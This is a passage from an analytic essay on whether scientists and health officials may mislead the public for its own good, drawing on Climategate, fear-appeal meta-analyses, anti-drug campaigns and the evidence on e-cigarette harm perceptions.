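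His example is "Climategate". In 2009, shortly before a major climate summit, emails between prominent climate scientists became public. In one, a scientist wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Phil Jones, who directed the research unit at the centre of the affair, admitted that the emails "do not read well". Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, points out that closer inspection revealed nothing like fraud. But the public had seen a private conversation without knowing how to interpret it.

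John concludes that scientists may sometimes "well-lead" people, which means saying something inaccurate to bring them to true beliefs. For instance, they might give a precise estimate of a future effect of climate change when the evidence supports only a hedged one. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, notes that John still treats honesty as the default. John also forbids "wishful speaking", which he defines as "communicating ill-established claims for non-epistemic ends" (quoted in Barimah, 2024, *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*). A scientist who exaggerated weak evidence to win votes for a climate policy would break this rule.

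Lepoutre applies the idea to expert panels. Suppose most members of a panel expect sea levels to rise by about the same amount, but one expects a very different amount. The dissenter may agree to keep quiet and let the common estimate stand as "the panel's position". Nobody has lied, but the public will think the panel is more united than it is. Philosophers call this "masking disagreement".

He defends the practice because many people take disagreement as a sign of bad science. The philosopher Karen Kovaka suggests that this is partly because science lessons celebrate rebels such as Galileo, which encourages people to doubt the mainstream view whenever someone dissents. Explaining that disagreement is normal would take time, and climate deniers would use that time to promote the dissenters. The dissenter on the panel may also accept that the common estimate is well supported. Unlike in the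 case of the ozone hole, the benefit here depends on people believing the falsehood, since a panel cannot announce that it is pretending to agree.

The argument is least persuasive where scientists agree. The public vastly underestimates the scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate, but telling people the true figure, which Lepoutre gives as 97%, would be enough to correct that mistake. Masking disagreement makes a difference only on questions that still divide scientists, and some listeners need to know that those scientists disagree.

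Imagine that nine members of a panel expect the sea to rise by half a metre and the tenth expects a full metre. A town planner who hears only "about half a metre" builds a sea wall for that rise. Had she heard about the dissenter, she might have given the higher estimate a 10% chance of being right. Suppose a metre's rise would cause £500 million of flood damage with the lower wall and none with a higher one. The expected loss from building the lower wall is then 0.1 × £500 million = £50 million, so the higher wall would be worth an extra £20 million. The falsehood may improve an ordinary reader's understanding of climate science but lead the planner into an expensive mistake. Lepoutre's defence covers messages to policymakers as well as to the public.

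The panel may be able to serve both of them honestly. Lepoutre cites a research review by Gustafson and Rice, which found that publicising disagreement between scientists consistently lowers trust, but that giving a range or admitting a gap in knowledge tends not to. The panel could therefore say, "We expect a rise of between half a metre and a metre, most likely near the lower end." This would tell the planner what she needs to know without exposing the public to the scientists' disagreement.

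John's critics also draw a different lesson from Climategate. Barimah argues that the scientists had not been open, and that if they had explained from the start how they weighed their evidence, their opponents would have had little to expose. This is probably too hopeful, since a determined opponent can find an embarrassing sentence in almost any collection of private emails. But secrecy made things worse. One scientist refused to share data with a critic whose aim, he wrote, was "to try and find something wrong with it".

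Moore adds that well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker, and fails if the speaker admits to it. Figdor points out that scientific bodies compete with companies, campaigners and news channels to be believed, and that some people trust those sources more. A panel that feigned unity would do little to persuade them.

### Who decides which truths matter?

Lepoutre's argument requires someone to judge that conveying one truth justifies losing another. He thinks scientists can make this judgment without promoting their own causes, provided they base it on what the audience cares about. Nearly everyone cares about their health or their descendants, so nearly everyone has reason to want to know that the ozone layer is damaged.

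Even so, the fact that ozone thins gradually will matter more to some people than to others. In 2008 the hole stretched towards the tip of South America. A family in southern Chile who saw the map and found themselves just outside the coloured area might take the hole literally, assume the shield was intact beyond its edge, and wrongly conclude that they didn't need to cover up in the sun.

Experts can also misjudge what the public needs. The economist Dani Rodrik, whom Moore quotes, says that his colleagues disagree in seminars about the effects of trade agreements but hide their caveats in public so as not to give "ammunition to the barbarians". They may sincerely believe they are leading people towards the truth about free trade, but a worker whose factory might close under an agreement would probably want to hear the caveats. Moore also cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of American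 doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient, in some cases because of an unsubstantiated fear of suicide. Those doctors had considered their patients' interests without letting the patients say what those interests were.

### Autonomy, trust and accountability

Lepoutre agrees with the objection that deception often violates people's autonomy. If officials misled the public to save masks for hospitals, they made it harder for someone who wanted above all to avoid infection to protect themselves, and used that person for someone else's benefit. But an educational falsehood is supposed to help people pursue their own goals, whatever those are. Someone who learns that climate change is real can respond by cutting their emissions or by supporting geoengineering.

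Lepoutre concedes that even a helpful falsehood bypasses people's reasoning, and he accepts the label "epistemic paternalism", which means interfering with how people inquire in order to improve what they know. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, applies the same label to John and rejects John's position. Lepoutre suggests that a patient could rationally agree in advance to let her doctor tell her something false if it would help her make a better-informed decision. But the public has not agreed to this, and a patient who had would know that some of what she heard might be untrue, which would make the simplification partly open.

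The objection about trust is harder for him to answer. Opponents who spread misinformation will also look for mistakes, so the circumstances that supposedly make a falsehood necessary also make it more likely to be exposed. In the break-even calculation for masks, this raises the expected harm from lying just when the speaker most wants to lie.

Lepoutre replies that motives matter, since people more readily forgive a lie told to surprise them on their birthday than one told to steal their savings. He admits that opponents would give the public a more sinister account of the scientists' motives. He also points out that honesty can reduce trust. *Lying increases trust in science* likewise argues that openness about good news raises trust in science while openness about bad news lowers it. But it recommends teaching people that science is fallible rather than lying to them.

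Lepoutre's last reply is that scientists already mask disagreement in front of hostile media, yet trust in science remains fairly high. This is weak evidence, because people who have never heard of the practice can't have lost trust over it. He draws only a tentative conclusion, saying that existing studies do not distinguish finely enough between kinds of falsehood, or between friendly and hostile settings, to settle the matter.

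The ozone hole's later reputation doesn't settle the question either. The University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"*, by the Green Watch team, describes online comments about climate policy that list the ozone hole with acid rain and the Millennium bug as past hoaxes or exaggerations. The commenters seem to doubt that the danger was real, rather than to object to the word "hole". Years after governments have dealt with a danger, people can easily think it never existed, and an accurate description in 1985 might not have prevented that.

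Finally, Lepoutre does not want scientists alone to decide when to mislead people. He recognises that the public cannot easily hold scientists to account for falsehoods it doesn't know about. But many theorists of democracy accept that officials may debate in private with safeguards, and he thinks similar safeguards could work here. Panels could include people with diverse values. A committee of scientifically literate advisers, or of randomly chosen citizens with some training, could question bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and publicly expose any falsehood that served no proper purpose.

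The comparison with private debate is imperfect because officials who meet in private can withhold their reasons without giving the public false information. The committee would also have to keep secret that the claims it approved were false. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people involved, as it would have for a lie about masks that all the agencies had to repeat. If 12 members each had an independent 5% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak would be about 46%. A smaller committee would be safer but less representative. If the committee instead published its decisions once the danger had passed, people would learn that scientists had misled them with official approval, and would have reason to question what scientists were currently telling them.

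## Anti-drug campaigns: whether frightening people works

One defence of letting people believe in a literal ozone hole is that they might not have been alarmed enough to hear that the ozone layer was only thinning. This assumes that alarming people gets them to act. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades by studying fear appeals, which are messages that stress the harm people will suffer if they don't follow the message's advice. In experiments, fear appeals usually work a little. Large anti-drug programmes have done worse, and one American advertising campaign may have made some teenagers more likely to try marijuana.

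### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

The communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential account, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In this model, people first consider how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether they can do anything about it. Their answer depends on whether they believe that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

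People who hold both beliefs try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. People who don't may try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. Making a message more frightening may therefore be useless or harmful when the people hearing it feel helpless.

Warnings often include an efficacy message, which tells people what they can do and that it will work. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives examples from earlier experiments. One message addressed response efficacy by calling a correct vaccination the most effective way to prevent tetanus. Another addressed self-efficacy by telling computer users that they could easily reduce the risk of a cyber-attack by logging out and using secure passwords. Efficacy messages are harder to write about things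 that individuals can barely influence, such as how companies build advanced AI.

### What the experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined experiments from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one, a neutral one or none. The researchers averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

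The average effect was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with the more frightening message would be closer to what it recommended than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message made no difference.

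Some kinds of message did better than others.

| Kind of message | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| With an efficacy message | 0.43 |
| Without an efficacy message | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Stresses that the harm is both severe and likely | 0.39 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 |

Messages also worked slightly better in samples with more women. But most of these comparisons are between different experiments, and messages that recommend a single action, such as a vaccination, may differ from the rest in other ways.

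Tannenbaum and colleagues found no category in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning, came closest. Their average effect was −0.11, but the confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18. Some individual experiments found negative effects. In a small one about bulimia, the effect was 1.40 when the message expressed high efficacy and −0.60 when it expressed low efficacy, but each figure came from only 22 people. In a larger experiment, with nearly 280 people per figure, the effect was 0.81 with high efficacy and −0.01 with low efficacy, so low efficacy removed the benefit but did no visible harm.

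Tannenbaum and colleagues tested an older theory that too much fear drives people away, using 21 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). The interval was wide, from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could still have helped or hurt modestly.

Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both meta-analyses, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that fear appeals are no panacea because their effect is small. She expected that teaching people the skills they need to change their behavior would usually work better.

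The psychologists Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and Robert Ruiter are more sceptical. They argue that threatening messages do nothing, or may backfire, unless people feel able to act. Their earlier meta-analysis, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, looked only at behaviour and found no reliable overall effect (*d* = 0.11, from eight comparisons). Frightening messages did 0.31 better when both kinds of efficacy were high than when either was low. Eight comparisons are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the result fits the idea that people agree with warnings more readily than they act on them.

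Kok and his colleagues also object that fear of harm is only one influence on behaviour. A smoker may know that cigarettes kill and still be unable to stop. Their critics accept that frightening people who feel helpless achieves little at best. The two sides mainly disagree about whether frightening them does harm.

Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, Bigsby and Albarracín found that frightening messages had more effect on intentions and behaviour if they explained that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were capable of it made no difference. This only partly fits Witte's model, though a sentence of encouragement may not be enough to convince people that they can do something difficult.

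### Police officers in the classroom

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, known as D.A.R.E., has sent police officers into American schools since 1983 to warn children about drugs. The original course relied heavily on lectures by the officers. Besides warning pupils, it tried to teach them how to refuse drugs, so its results don't measure the effect of fear alone.

*Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited* (West and O'Neal, 2004) pooled published evaluations of D.A.R.E. and found almost no average effect on alcohol, tobacco and illegal drug use. The effect was *d* = 0.023, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.08, which is less than a tenth of the average effect in the fear experiments. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) examined 20 studies and also found effects below the usual threshold for "small". Henry Barry, a doctor who appraised West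 and O'Neal's review, faulted them for not describing any search for unpublished studies. But researchers tend to publish successes more readily than failures, so the missing studies would probably not have made the programme look more effective. Barry also concluded that it was ineffective.

D.A.R.E. has since adopted a different curriculum, *keepin' it REAL*, with more discussion and role play. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, found less drinking and vaping than expected among ten- and eleven-year-olds who took it. They surveyed 6,122 pupils beforehand, but the pandemic disrupted the study and only 24.3% gave usable answers a year later. The study also had no real control group, so the researchers used data from earlier studies to estimate how each pupil would have behaved without the lessons. The result is encouraging but much less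 reliable than one from a randomised trial. It also provides little evidence about fear, because the new course mostly teaches general skills such as making decisions and getting on with others.

### The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign

Between 1998 and 2004 Congress gave the White House drug office over $1.2 billion for a campaign to keep young people off drugs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the advertisements in *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). Some taught ways to refuse drugs. Others said that most young people didn't use drugs, or warned of consequences such as worse school results and the loss of parents' approval. In 2002 the drug office made these warnings the focus of a new initiative against marijuana.

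*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) evaluated the campaign using a nationally representative sample of 8,117 people aged 9 to 18. Researchers interviewed them up to four times between September 1999 and June 2004, with 5,126 taking part in the last round. Because the advertisements ran nationwide, the researchers could not randomly choose who saw them. Instead, they compared young people who remembered seeing many advertisements with those who remembered few, adjusting for other differences. Interviewers played recent advertisements on a laptop to help people remember. The main analyses followed those who had not used marijuana, to see what they thought and did by the next interview.

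The campaign reached its audience. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) reports that more than 94% of those interviewed recalled at least one anti-drug message a month, with a median of two or three a week. But most analyses found no effect, and the exceptions among young people were mostly the opposite of what the campaign intended. Of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% said at the next interview that they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more.

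We can put this difference on the same scale as the effects in the experiments. The odds of intending to avoid marijuana were 0.823/0.177 = 4.65 in the first group and 0.784/0.216 = 3.63 in the second, a ratio of 0.78. Tannenbaum and colleagues converted odds ratios by taking the natural logarithm and dividing by 1.81, which here gives −0.14. That is about half the size of the average effect in the experiments, and in the opposite direction.

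Young people who saw more advertisements also went on to report weaker social norms against drugs. Between the third and fourth interviews, they were slightly more likely to start using marijuana (coefficient 0.11, confidence interval 0.00 to 0.22). This is weak evidence of harm, because the interval touches zero and the study included many analyses. GAO reports that higher exposure was also associated with more initiation among girls and among those aged 12½ to 13, but some subgroups can show such results by chance. The evidence that the campaign failed to reduce drug use is much stronger than the evidence that it increased drug use.

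Surveys showed marijuana use among young people falling between 2002 and 2004, so without this evaluation officials could easily have claimed success. But young people who had seen more of the advertisements did no better than those who had seen fewer.

The drug office said that the study was poorly suited to measuring the campaign's impact and that the campaign had since changed. GAO judged the study sound. It conceded that nobody had tested the latest version of the campaign, but noted that the change of direction in 2002 had not helped. It advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until there was credible evidence that the advertisements worked, and by 2008 Congress had cut the annual budget from $99 million to $60 million.

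Later analyses of the campaign, including Scheier (2010), have been less uniformly negative. The review *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* describes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which marijuana users who liked the campaign's advertisements used less marijuana at follow-up. The study found no such link among non-users, the campaign's main target. Users who were already thinking of stopping may also have liked the advertisements more, so the advertisements may not have caused the lower use.

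The drug office later relaunched the campaign as *Above the Influence*, which presented refusing drugs as a way to be independent. Two evaluations linked the new campaign to less marijuana use among young people, though one found this only among eighth-grade girls. The two versions of the campaign differed in too many ways to attribute these results to the change of tone alone.

### Why experiments and campaigns disagree

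The lack of random assignment may explain part of the gap between the experiments and the campaign. Teenagers already drawn to drugs might have noticed more anti-drug advertisements, and statistical adjustment may not have fully removed such differences. But randomised trials of media campaigns have also been disappointing. EUDA's *Media campaigns for the prevention of illicit drug use in young people*, a summary by the European Union's drugs agency, gives the pooled result of five trials with 5,470 participants as −0.02, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.12. That interval includes a small benefit, but not one as large as the average in the fear experiments.

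The two kinds of study also measure different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. In about four in five of their samples, participants answered the questions on the day they saw the message. The effects did not shrink consistently in experiments with longer delays, so fading memory may not be the main problem. But staying off drugs means refusing them repeatedly, and fear appeals had half as much effect on repeated actions as on single ones.

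Experiments usually compare people who see a message with people who see little or nothing, whereas the campaign added to what teenagers were already hearing from parents, teachers and television. Hornik and Jacobsohn estimate that teenagers saw about one minute of its advertisements a week. A fifteen-second warning might impress someone who had never considered the danger, but most American teenagers must already have known that adults disapproved of marijuana.

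Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that constant anti-drug advertisements made drug use seem common, so some teenagers concluded that their friends were trying marijuana and became more willing to try it themselves. GAO reports that teenagers who had seen more of the campaign did think more of their peers used marijuana. Experimenters who show people one message and ask how dangerous marijuana is would probably miss this effect.

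Mass campaigns do not always fail. Hornik and Jacobsohn point out that large anti-tobacco campaigns and some small anti-drug experiments have had better results.

### Frightening people without misleading them

Studies of fear appeals rarely separate true warnings, such as "Fentanyl can kill you the first time you take it," from false ones, such as "One puff of marijuana will ruin your life." Some of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined used invented threats, which makes it easier to control what participants already know. But Tannenbaum and colleagues did not sort messages by accuracy, so their analysis can't show whether false warnings work better than true ones.

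The evaluations of D.A.R.E. and the media campaign also do not show that lying about drugs backfires, because they did not classify the lessons or advertisements as accurate or exaggerated. A warning that drugs may harm your school results is not obviously false. These programmes may have failed even though the people who made them believed what they were saying.

The comparison between high and moderate fear is more useful for judging exaggeration. If the truth about a drug is already moderately frightening, an honest warning seems likely to work about as well as an exaggerated one. Exaggeration is more tempting when the truth is mild, because it might make a weak warning more persuasive, but it would do so by misleading people about the risk.

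Researchers who count every anti-drug answer as an improvement can overlook that a programme has made pupils' beliefs less accurate. Hansen and colleagues asked pupils how many people their age got drunk at least once a month, and gave the highest score to "none". That answer is probably close to the truth for ten-year-olds, but it would get the highest score even where it was wrong.

Fear appeals work better when they say that the recommended action is effective, so a campaigner has a reason to exaggerate the remedy as well as the danger. Under Witte's model, though, people only have to believe that the action works, and if it does, the campaigner can tell them so without exaggerating.

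### Does exaggerating one drug discredit warnings about others?

Critics of anti-drug education often say that exaggerating the dangers of marijuana makes young people disbelieve warnings about heroin. This is a specific case of the worry about the mask advice, that people who catch officials misleading them will ignore what officials say next.

The reasoning is plausible. Suppose a pupil thinks there is an 80% chance that the officer teaching a drugs lesson is reliable. Reliable officers' warnings are right 90% of the time, and unreliable officers' 40%. The pupil then learns from friends that the warning about marijuana was wrong. A reliable officer would make such a mistake 10% of the time and an unreliable one 60%, so the chance that this officer is reliable falls to

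(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%.

The pupil's confidence in the officer's warning about heroin falls from 80% to 60%. These figures are invented. The drop would be smaller for a pupil with other reasons to fear heroin, such as knowing someone who died of an overdose. There would be no drop if the pupil never discovered the mistake, or blamed it on one careless officer and heard about heroin from someone else.

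Some indirect evidence comes from a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include in their meta-analysis. Frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on people's intentions, whether or not they used the drug (the two estimates were −0.05 and −0.17, neither clearly different from zero). A frightening message about an invented drug had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the meta-analysis.

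One interpretation is that people who had used marijuana, or knew others who had, could compare the warning with experience, while nobody could check a claim about a drug that didn't exist. But people also had settled opinions about marijuana and none about the invented drug, and opinions are easier to form than to change. The experiment shows that a warning can fail on a familiar drug and succeed on an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't show that hearing an exaggeration about marijuana made anyone doubt a warning about the invented drug.

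The evaluation of the media campaign can't fill this gap, because its drug-related results were all about marijuana. D.A.R.E. offers a slightly better test, since its evaluators also measured alcohol, tobacco and other illegal drugs. If its lessons had commonly exaggerated and pupils had rebelled against everything they were told, we would expect them to use more of these substances than other pupils. West and O'Neal found almost no difference, and their confidence interval rules out all but a very small average harm. Some pupils may still have lost trust while others benefited, and the effects cancelled out. Nobody recorded how much each officer exaggerated.

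Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by giving one group an exaggerated warning about a mild drug and another group an accurate one. Both groups would then learn the facts about that drug and read the same accurate warning about a more dangerous drug. If the first group believed the warning about the more dangerous drug less than the second group did, the critics would be right that exaggeration makes later warnings less credible, and the size of the difference would help show by how much.

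## E-cigarettes: "no tobacco product is safe"

The warning "No tobacco product is safe" is hard to call inaccurate, though some anti-drug warnings may have exaggerated. American health agencies and tobacco companies have both used versions of it for decades. It covers e-cigarettes because American regulators class them as tobacco products. An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine, and the user inhales the vapour. A smoker who hears the warning may conclude that switching products is pointless, which would be a serious mistake. About half of British smokers now believe that vaping is at least as harmful as smoking.

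### How harmful vaping is, and whether it helps smokers quit

Nicotine keeps people smoking, but other substances in tobacco smoke cause most of the harm. E-cigarettes don't burn tobacco, so regulated ones expose users to lower levels of those substances. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, updated its review of e-cigarettes in August 2026. The review's senior author, Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, says in Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* that there is "very strong evidence" that regulated nicotine e-cigarettes are substantially less harmful than smoking.

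*Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, the summary of Cochrane's review, covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers. Of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to stop smoking, an estimated 8 to 10 quit for at least six months. About 6 do so with nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, and 5 with counselling alone or no support. Cochrane is confident that e-cigarettes work better than nicotine replacement. It is less sure about the comparison with counselling or no support, because people in those trials knew which treatment they were getting.

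Serious unwanted effects were rare, but nobody has followed vapers for long enough to know the effects of decades of vaping. The findings also don't apply to illicit vapes, which may contain harmful chemicals. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026), respiratory pharmacist Darush Attar-Zadeh points out that the trials do not show that vaping beats the best nicotine replacement, which combines a patch with a faster-acting product and counselling. These are good reasons to call the size of the difference in risk uncertain, but not to treat vaping and smoking as equally dangerous.

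### A mistake that has spread

In 2012, when e-cigarettes were new, 43.5% of American smokers said they didn't know how harmful they were compared with cigarettes, and only 11.7% thought they were at least as harmful, according to *Changing Perceptions of Harm of e-Cigarette vs Cigarette Use Among Adults*. By 2017, the share who didn't know had fallen to 27.1%, but the share who thought e-cigarettes were at least as harmful had risen to 39.4%.

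UT Southwestern's *Is vaping more harmful than smoking cigarettes* (2026) reports that the share of all American adults who thought e-cigarettes *more* harmful than cigarettes rose from about 3% in 2012 to over 30% in 2022. The share who thought them less harmful fell from about 51% to 17%.

Beliefs in Britain have moved the same way, according to *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults* (2026), an annual survey by the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH).

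| Year | Adults who think vaping at least as harmful as smoking | Smokers who think so | Smokers who think vaping less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8% | 10% | 49% |
| 2019 | 26% | 22% | 48% |
| 2020 | 37% | 34% | 39% |
| 2022 | 33% | 32% | 42% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 2026 | 54% | 52% | 29% |

In other surveys, the share of accurate answers was even lower. In *Changes in harm perceptions of e-cigarettes compared with cigarettes*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found through telephone interviews that only 18.7% of British smokers thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes in June 2025. Health workers are not much better informed. In ASH's 2026 survey, 52% of the 856 respondents who worked in health or social care thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

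The jump in 2020 followed an outbreak of lung injuries in the United States. In 2019 thousands of vapers fell ill, most after using contaminated products containing THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis. Jackson, Tattan-Birch and colleagues (2024) recount in *Trends in Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes vs Cigarettes Among Adults Who Smoke* that the CDC blamed vaping in general before the cause was clear, and named the illness "e-cigarette, or vaping product, use-associated lung injury". The name didn't indicate that smokers who had switched to regulated nicotine vapes had little reason to fear the illness.

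The Hospitalist (2022) reports that, in a study led by Priti Bandi of the American Cancer Society, the share of American adults who thought e-cigarettes more harmful than cigarettes rose from 6.8% in 2018 to 28.3% in 2020. Among people who held this belief, the share who smoked but did not vape rose from 8.4% in 2019 to 16.3% in 2020. Bandi thinks the change in beliefs may have changed behaviour. But the survey questioned different people each year, so many existing smokers could also have come to share the belief.

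In England the effect of the outbreak was brief. The share of smokers who thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes dropped to about 25% in early 2020 and recovered by the end of the year. Beliefs became less accurate again from 2021, when disposable vapes became popular with young people and newspapers reported on the trend. ASH suspects that much of this coverage failed to distinguish the harms of vaping from those of smoking. The outbreak explains one sharp change, but the mistaken belief was already spreading before 2019 and has spread further since.

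### The right to know more than "not safe"

The slogan is older than e-cigarettes. In 1981 the US Surgeon General reported, "There is no safe cigarette and no safe level of consumption." Soon afterwards U.S. Tobacco advertised Skoal Bandits, pouches of smokeless tobacco, with the line "Take a pouch instead of a puff." *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* describes how a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader petitioned for warnings in 1984, arguing that the advertisement implied the pouches were safe. American smokeless tobacco later carried the label "This product is not a safe alternative to cigarettes."

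The campaigners were trying to correct one misleading message, and they had good reason to distrust companies that hinted at safer tobacco. Companies also sold health-conscious smokers "light" cigarettes, which turned out to be no safer than ordinary ones.

Kozlowski and Edwards nevertheless argued in 2005 that the slogan, on its own, violates people's right to information about their health. They base this right on autonomy, because someone who chooses in ignorance gets what they really want only by accident. Doctors accept the same principle when they ask for informed consent, and product safety experts think a warning should be forceful enough to convey how great the danger is.

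"No tobacco product is safe" does not explain how the risks of different products compare. By the time Kozlowski and Edwards wrote, 95% of Americans already told pollsters that smoking was harmful. A warning that there is "no safe automobile" would also be true, but it would not help someone choose a car. A smoker could accept the slogan and still wrongly believe that light cigarettes were safer than ordinary ones, or that smokeless tobacco was no safer than cigarettes.

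It is harder to say whether officials knowingly misled anyone. Comparing products takes more evidence than calling them all unsafe, so a cautious agency might choose the slogan without meaning to deceive. But the US National Institute on Aging went further, telling readers that smokeless tobacco was not safer than cigarettes, a claim it agreed to change after a complaint. At least some experts were willing to mislead the public on purpose. When Kozlowski and Edwards submitted their paper, two anonymous reviewers defended untrue messages about smokeless tobacco, arguing that the truth might do more harm than good.

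Kozlowski and Edwards reply that people's right to information does not depend on how they will use it, and that forecasts of overall harm are too unreliable to justify deception. A government that thinks a product is too dangerous can restrict or ban it and explain why. Director made a similar suggestion about masks. Voters can see and object to a ban, unlike a deception.

### Whether correcting the mistake changes behaviour

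*Interventions to change vaping harm perceptions and associations between harm perceptions* (East, Simonavičius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 85 studies. Some tested messages about vaping, and others followed people to see whether their beliefs predicted what they did later.

Messages can correct the mistaken belief that vaping is as harmful as smoking, at least for a short time, but they can also cause it. Warnings about the harms of vaping strengthened this belief in five of eight studies of adults and in both studies of young people. Even an honest statement of uncertainty can have this effect. In an experiment with 2,400 American and British smokers, those who read tweets such as "We still do not know how safe vaping is" became less likely to think that e-cigarettes contain fewer toxins than cigarettes. Smokers who read that vaping was as dangerous as smoking, or worse, became less willing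 to consider vaping. American smokers who read the opposite falsehood, that vapes were completely harmless, became more willing, which may have encouraged some of them to make a healthier choice.

An earlier review described by East and colleagues found that telling people vaping is less harmful than smoking increased their intentions to quit smoking or switch to vaping. None of its 31 studies measured whether they did so. The evidence on behaviour comes mostly from studies that followed people without trying to change their beliefs. Five of six such studies of adults found either that people who thought vaping less harmful were more likely to switch or cut down on smoking, or that people who thought it at least as harmful were more likely to relapse. These studies had a high risk of bias, and smokers who already wanted to switch may have been more inclined to believe vaping is safer. In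 one study, the link with switching disappeared when researchers compared more closely matched people.

ASH asked smokers who didn't vape whether they would be interested in a free vape from a health professional. Of those who thought vaping was less harmful than smoking, 52% were interested, compared with 37% of those who thought the two were equally harmful. If correcting 1,000 smokers in the second group closed this gap, and all 150 newly interested people tried to quit by vaping instead of without help, Cochrane's estimates imply that 3 to 5 more in every 100 of them would stop smoking, or 4.5 to 7.5 people. About 2.4 million British smokers who don't vape think vaping is at least as harmful as smoking, so the same rate would give roughly 11,000 to 18,000 more ex-smokers. This is a generous estimate of what a message could do, but smoking is so dangerous that even a much smaller gain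 would be worthwhile.

The mistake can also lead vapers back to cigarettes. ASH surveyed people who had used a particular method to try to quit vaping. Of those who thought vaping was more harmful than smoking, 33% said they had used smoking to quit, compared with 14% of those who thought it was less harmful.

### Two audiences with opposite needs

Knowing that vaping is safer than smoking is of little use to teenagers who have never smoked, because their alternative is to do neither. American officials had reason to worry about them. In 2019, 27.5% of high-school students reported using e-cigarettes, according to HINTS, the National Cancer Institute's survey programme.

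Research gives this worry some support. East and colleagues found nine studies of young people on the question, and in eight of them, those who saw less harm in vaping were more likely to start or to vape more. In four of seven studies, the same was true of those who believed, correctly, that vaping is less harmful than smoking. Telling smokers this might therefore help them quit but also make vaping more attractive to their children.

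The 2019 outbreak may even have protected some teenagers by frightening them. *Media Reports and Knowledge of e-Cigarette or Vaping Use-Associated Lung Injury* found that California adolescents who had heard of the outbreak were more likely to think vaping extremely harmful. Vaping among American adolescents fell from 20.2% in 2019 to 13.3%. But schools closed for COVID-19 soon after the outbreak, and the United States raised the minimum age for buying e-cigarettes from 18 to 21 in 2019, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from fear.

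A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *v* be the harm of vaping as a fraction of the harm of smoking, and *g* the share of new vapers who go on to smoke because they vaped. Each smoker who switches completely avoids 1 − *v* of harm. Each non-smoker who takes up vaping suffers *v* + *g*(1 − *v*). An honest message does more good than harm as long as the number of new vapers for each smoker who switches stays below

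(1 − *v*) / (*v* + *g*(1 − *v*)).

| | No new vapers go on to smoke | One in five do | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping does 10% of the harm of smoking | 9.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Vaping does 30% of the harm | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

These values of *v* and *g* are invented. The model also gives everyone's harm equal weight, although a teenager who starts now may vape for longer than a middle-aged smoker has left to live. But some teenagers who vape would otherwise have smoked, and they are better off vaping. Someone who thinks vaping is almost harmless and rarely leads to smoking should want smokers told the truth, even if several teenagers start vaping for each smoker who switches. Someone who doubts both points has a reason to prefer the blunt slogan, but those doubts are not a reason to think that only a misleading message would keep teenagers away.

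Warnings for teenagers can be both true and relevant to them. In a randomised experiment with 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17, advertisements from the Food and Drug Administration's campaign *The Real Cost* warned of lung damage and addiction. They increased the teenagers' sense of both risks for at least three weeks, without claiming that vaping is as bad as smoking. Another American campaign, *Rethink Vape*, did tell young people that vaping was no less harmful than smoking.

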